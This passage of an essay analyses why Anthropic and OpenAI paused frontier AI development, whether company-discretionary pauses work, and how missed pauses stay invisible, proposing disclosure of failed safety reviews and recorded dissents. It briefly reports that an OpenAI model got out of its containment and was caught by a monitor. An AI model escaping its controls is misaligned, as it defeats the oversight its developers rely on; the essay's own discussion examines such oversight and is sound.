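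Mowshowitz welcomed the decision anyway, particularly OpenAI's willingness to be "loud about it". He suggested that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead at the time, could respond by holding back its largest models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Because of antitrust concerns, he wanted Anthropic to do this without announcing or promising anything. Defenders of discretionary pauses rarely mention this advantage, that two companies can slow down in turn without an agreement that a competition authority might object to, though either can speed up again without telling the other.

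Anthropic's motives are the hardest to separate. Amodei had argued since September that the industry should slow down, so the delay is consistent with what he says he believes. But the company had also just gone public, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters that day. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. METR had drawn attention to how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and the party about to take control of Congress had made AI regulation a priority. The delay answered several of these critics at once, so it was good publicity even if it was also sincere.

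Rumours also spread that weekend that Anthropic's models had found ways to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that some experts thought the claims overblown. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. A discovery by a model isn't a security incident, so this doesn't contradict Amodei, and neither company has linked it to the delay. But such a discovery would be a strong reason to guard the next model's weights more carefully.

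I don't think the autumn's events can settle which of these motives mattered most. The danger and the public alarm grew together, for the same reasons, so a company responding to either would have paused at about the same times. We would learn more from seeing a company take a long, expensive pause when nobody was paying attention, or refuse a popular one because it thought the pause unnecessary.

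These pauses also do not test Amodei's broader promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused to fix a problem they expected to be able to fix, and each planned to resume afterwards. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognize in time that AI could not be built safely, and then stop.

### The pauses that nobody sees

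To judge whether discretion works, we need to know how often companies paused when they should have. The autumn's decisions don't tell us how many occasions called for a pause. Suppose all three pauses in the table were necessary. If those were the only occasions that called for one, the companies' record was perfect, but if there were thirty, they paused only a tenth of the time. The same announcements would have appeared in either case.

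A company that decides not to pause usually has nothing to report. Google has released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, and Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". One reaction to Amodei's essay contrasted Google with Anthropic on this point. Google's release dates are consistent with it having considered a pause and found good reasons against it, paused something internally without announcing it, or never discussed the matter.

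Accidents reveal some missed pauses. OpenAI appears to have missed one when it trained between late August and 20 September, since it later found holes in the defences it had relied on. It searched for them because a model had got out and a monitor had detected it. But most risky decisions turn out fine. If failing to pause when it should leads to a visible incident 5 per cent of the time, a company could do so 20 times and still have about a 36 per cent chance of no visible incidents.

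The companies could supply much of the missing information. OpenAI could publish how many models have failed each of its safety reviews and how many have passed despite an objection. Its guidelines for safety cases call for staff to record dissents before a training run. If embedded evaluators could read those dissents, they could count how often someone asked for a pause and managers decided against it.
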